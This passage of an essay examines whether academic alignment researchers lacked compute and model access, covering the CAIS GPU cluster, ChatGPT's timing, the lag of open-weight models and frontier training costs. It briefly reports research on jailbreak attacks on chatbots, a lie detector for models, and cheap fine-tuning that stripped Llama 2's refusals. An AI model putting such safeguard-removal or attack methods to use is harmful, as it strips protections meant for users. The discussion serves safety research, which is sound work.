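The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, gave safety researchers their own cluster. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* describes 256 A100 GPUs that researchers can use for free, with help from staff. According to CAIS's application form, each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory and fast links connect the servers. A single job can therefore use many GPUs at once, a capability many campus clusters lacked.

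Running all year, 256 GPUs provide about 2.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $6.6 million to rent at the 2022 price. That is enough to run the reinforcement learning used to train InstructGPT about 160 times, or to pretrain GPT-3 between two and three times, if nobody else used the machine.

CAIS names 16 professors among its users, including some at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich, and lists more than 50 papers and projects. These include Zou and colleagues' attack on chatbots and a lie detector that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and judges from the answers whether it lied. Another project spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning Llama 2 so that it refused almost no harmful requests, which is a good argument against releasing weights. The list also includes projects that count as safety research only in a broad sense, such as work on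 Android malware and on bugs in ordinary software.

Demand for the cluster suggests that some alignment researchers still lacked compute after they had the weights. The application form gave priority to professors because capacity was limited, and CAIS later closed the form. By September 2025, CAIS accepted new outside users only if they had AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Some demand is to be expected when GPUs are free, but these applicants had to have a safety project in mind.

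### ChatGPT arrived in the same months

The release of open weights is not a clean test of the compute explanation, because other things changed around the same time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, between the releases of BLOOM and LLaMA, and soon nearly every computer science student had used a large language model. Opinion among researchers had been moving towards safety even before ChatGPT.

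Interest in alignment research and funding for it then grew together. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on advanced AI, including universities. A professor who started an alignment project in 2023 might have been motivated by downloadable models, interested students, available grants or all three.

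Comparing work on Llama with research that never needed new weights, such as alignment theory and studies of GPT-2, could help separate the effects of interest and access. Interest was probably the main cause if both grew equally fast, and access probably was if only the work on Llama grew quickly. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for alignment. The interpretability papers suggest that interest mattered more, since so many of them used weak models, but they come from one review and do not show how fast each kind of work grew.

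The months between May and November 2022 are also informative because OPT was available and ChatGPT was not. Burns and colleagues published their paper just after this period, and none of the six models they used was OPT or BLOOM. But seven months is a short time for academic research.

Even on the most favourable reading, the test cannot separate the lack of access to a model's internals from the cost of pretraining, because downloading a model removes both obstacles. Academics who took up alignment in 2023 may have needed the access much more than the savings.

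### What is still out of reach

The best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a combined index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

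Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably fairer. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

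A university may still be unable to run a model it has downloaded. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Even if each weight is stored in half a byte, the model takes up 1,400 gigabytes, more than NDIF's largest server can hold. Loading it alone would require 18 A100s, while the typical academic in the 2024 hardware survey could use four GPUs.

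Outside academics still cannot study the internals of closed models, whatever their budget. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the kind of access NDIF provides without giving away their weights, and have encouraged them to do so. Until they do, academics can study an open model with similar scores, but it was trained differently and may have different faults, so a probe that finds no sign of deception in Kimi is little reassurance about Claude.

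University labs are even less able to run experiments on how frontier models are trained. According to Transformer, a frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars. At the speed assumed for A100s in the earlier cost table, the CAIS cluster would take about 590 years to train Grok 4 once, and comparing two training methods would take twice as long.
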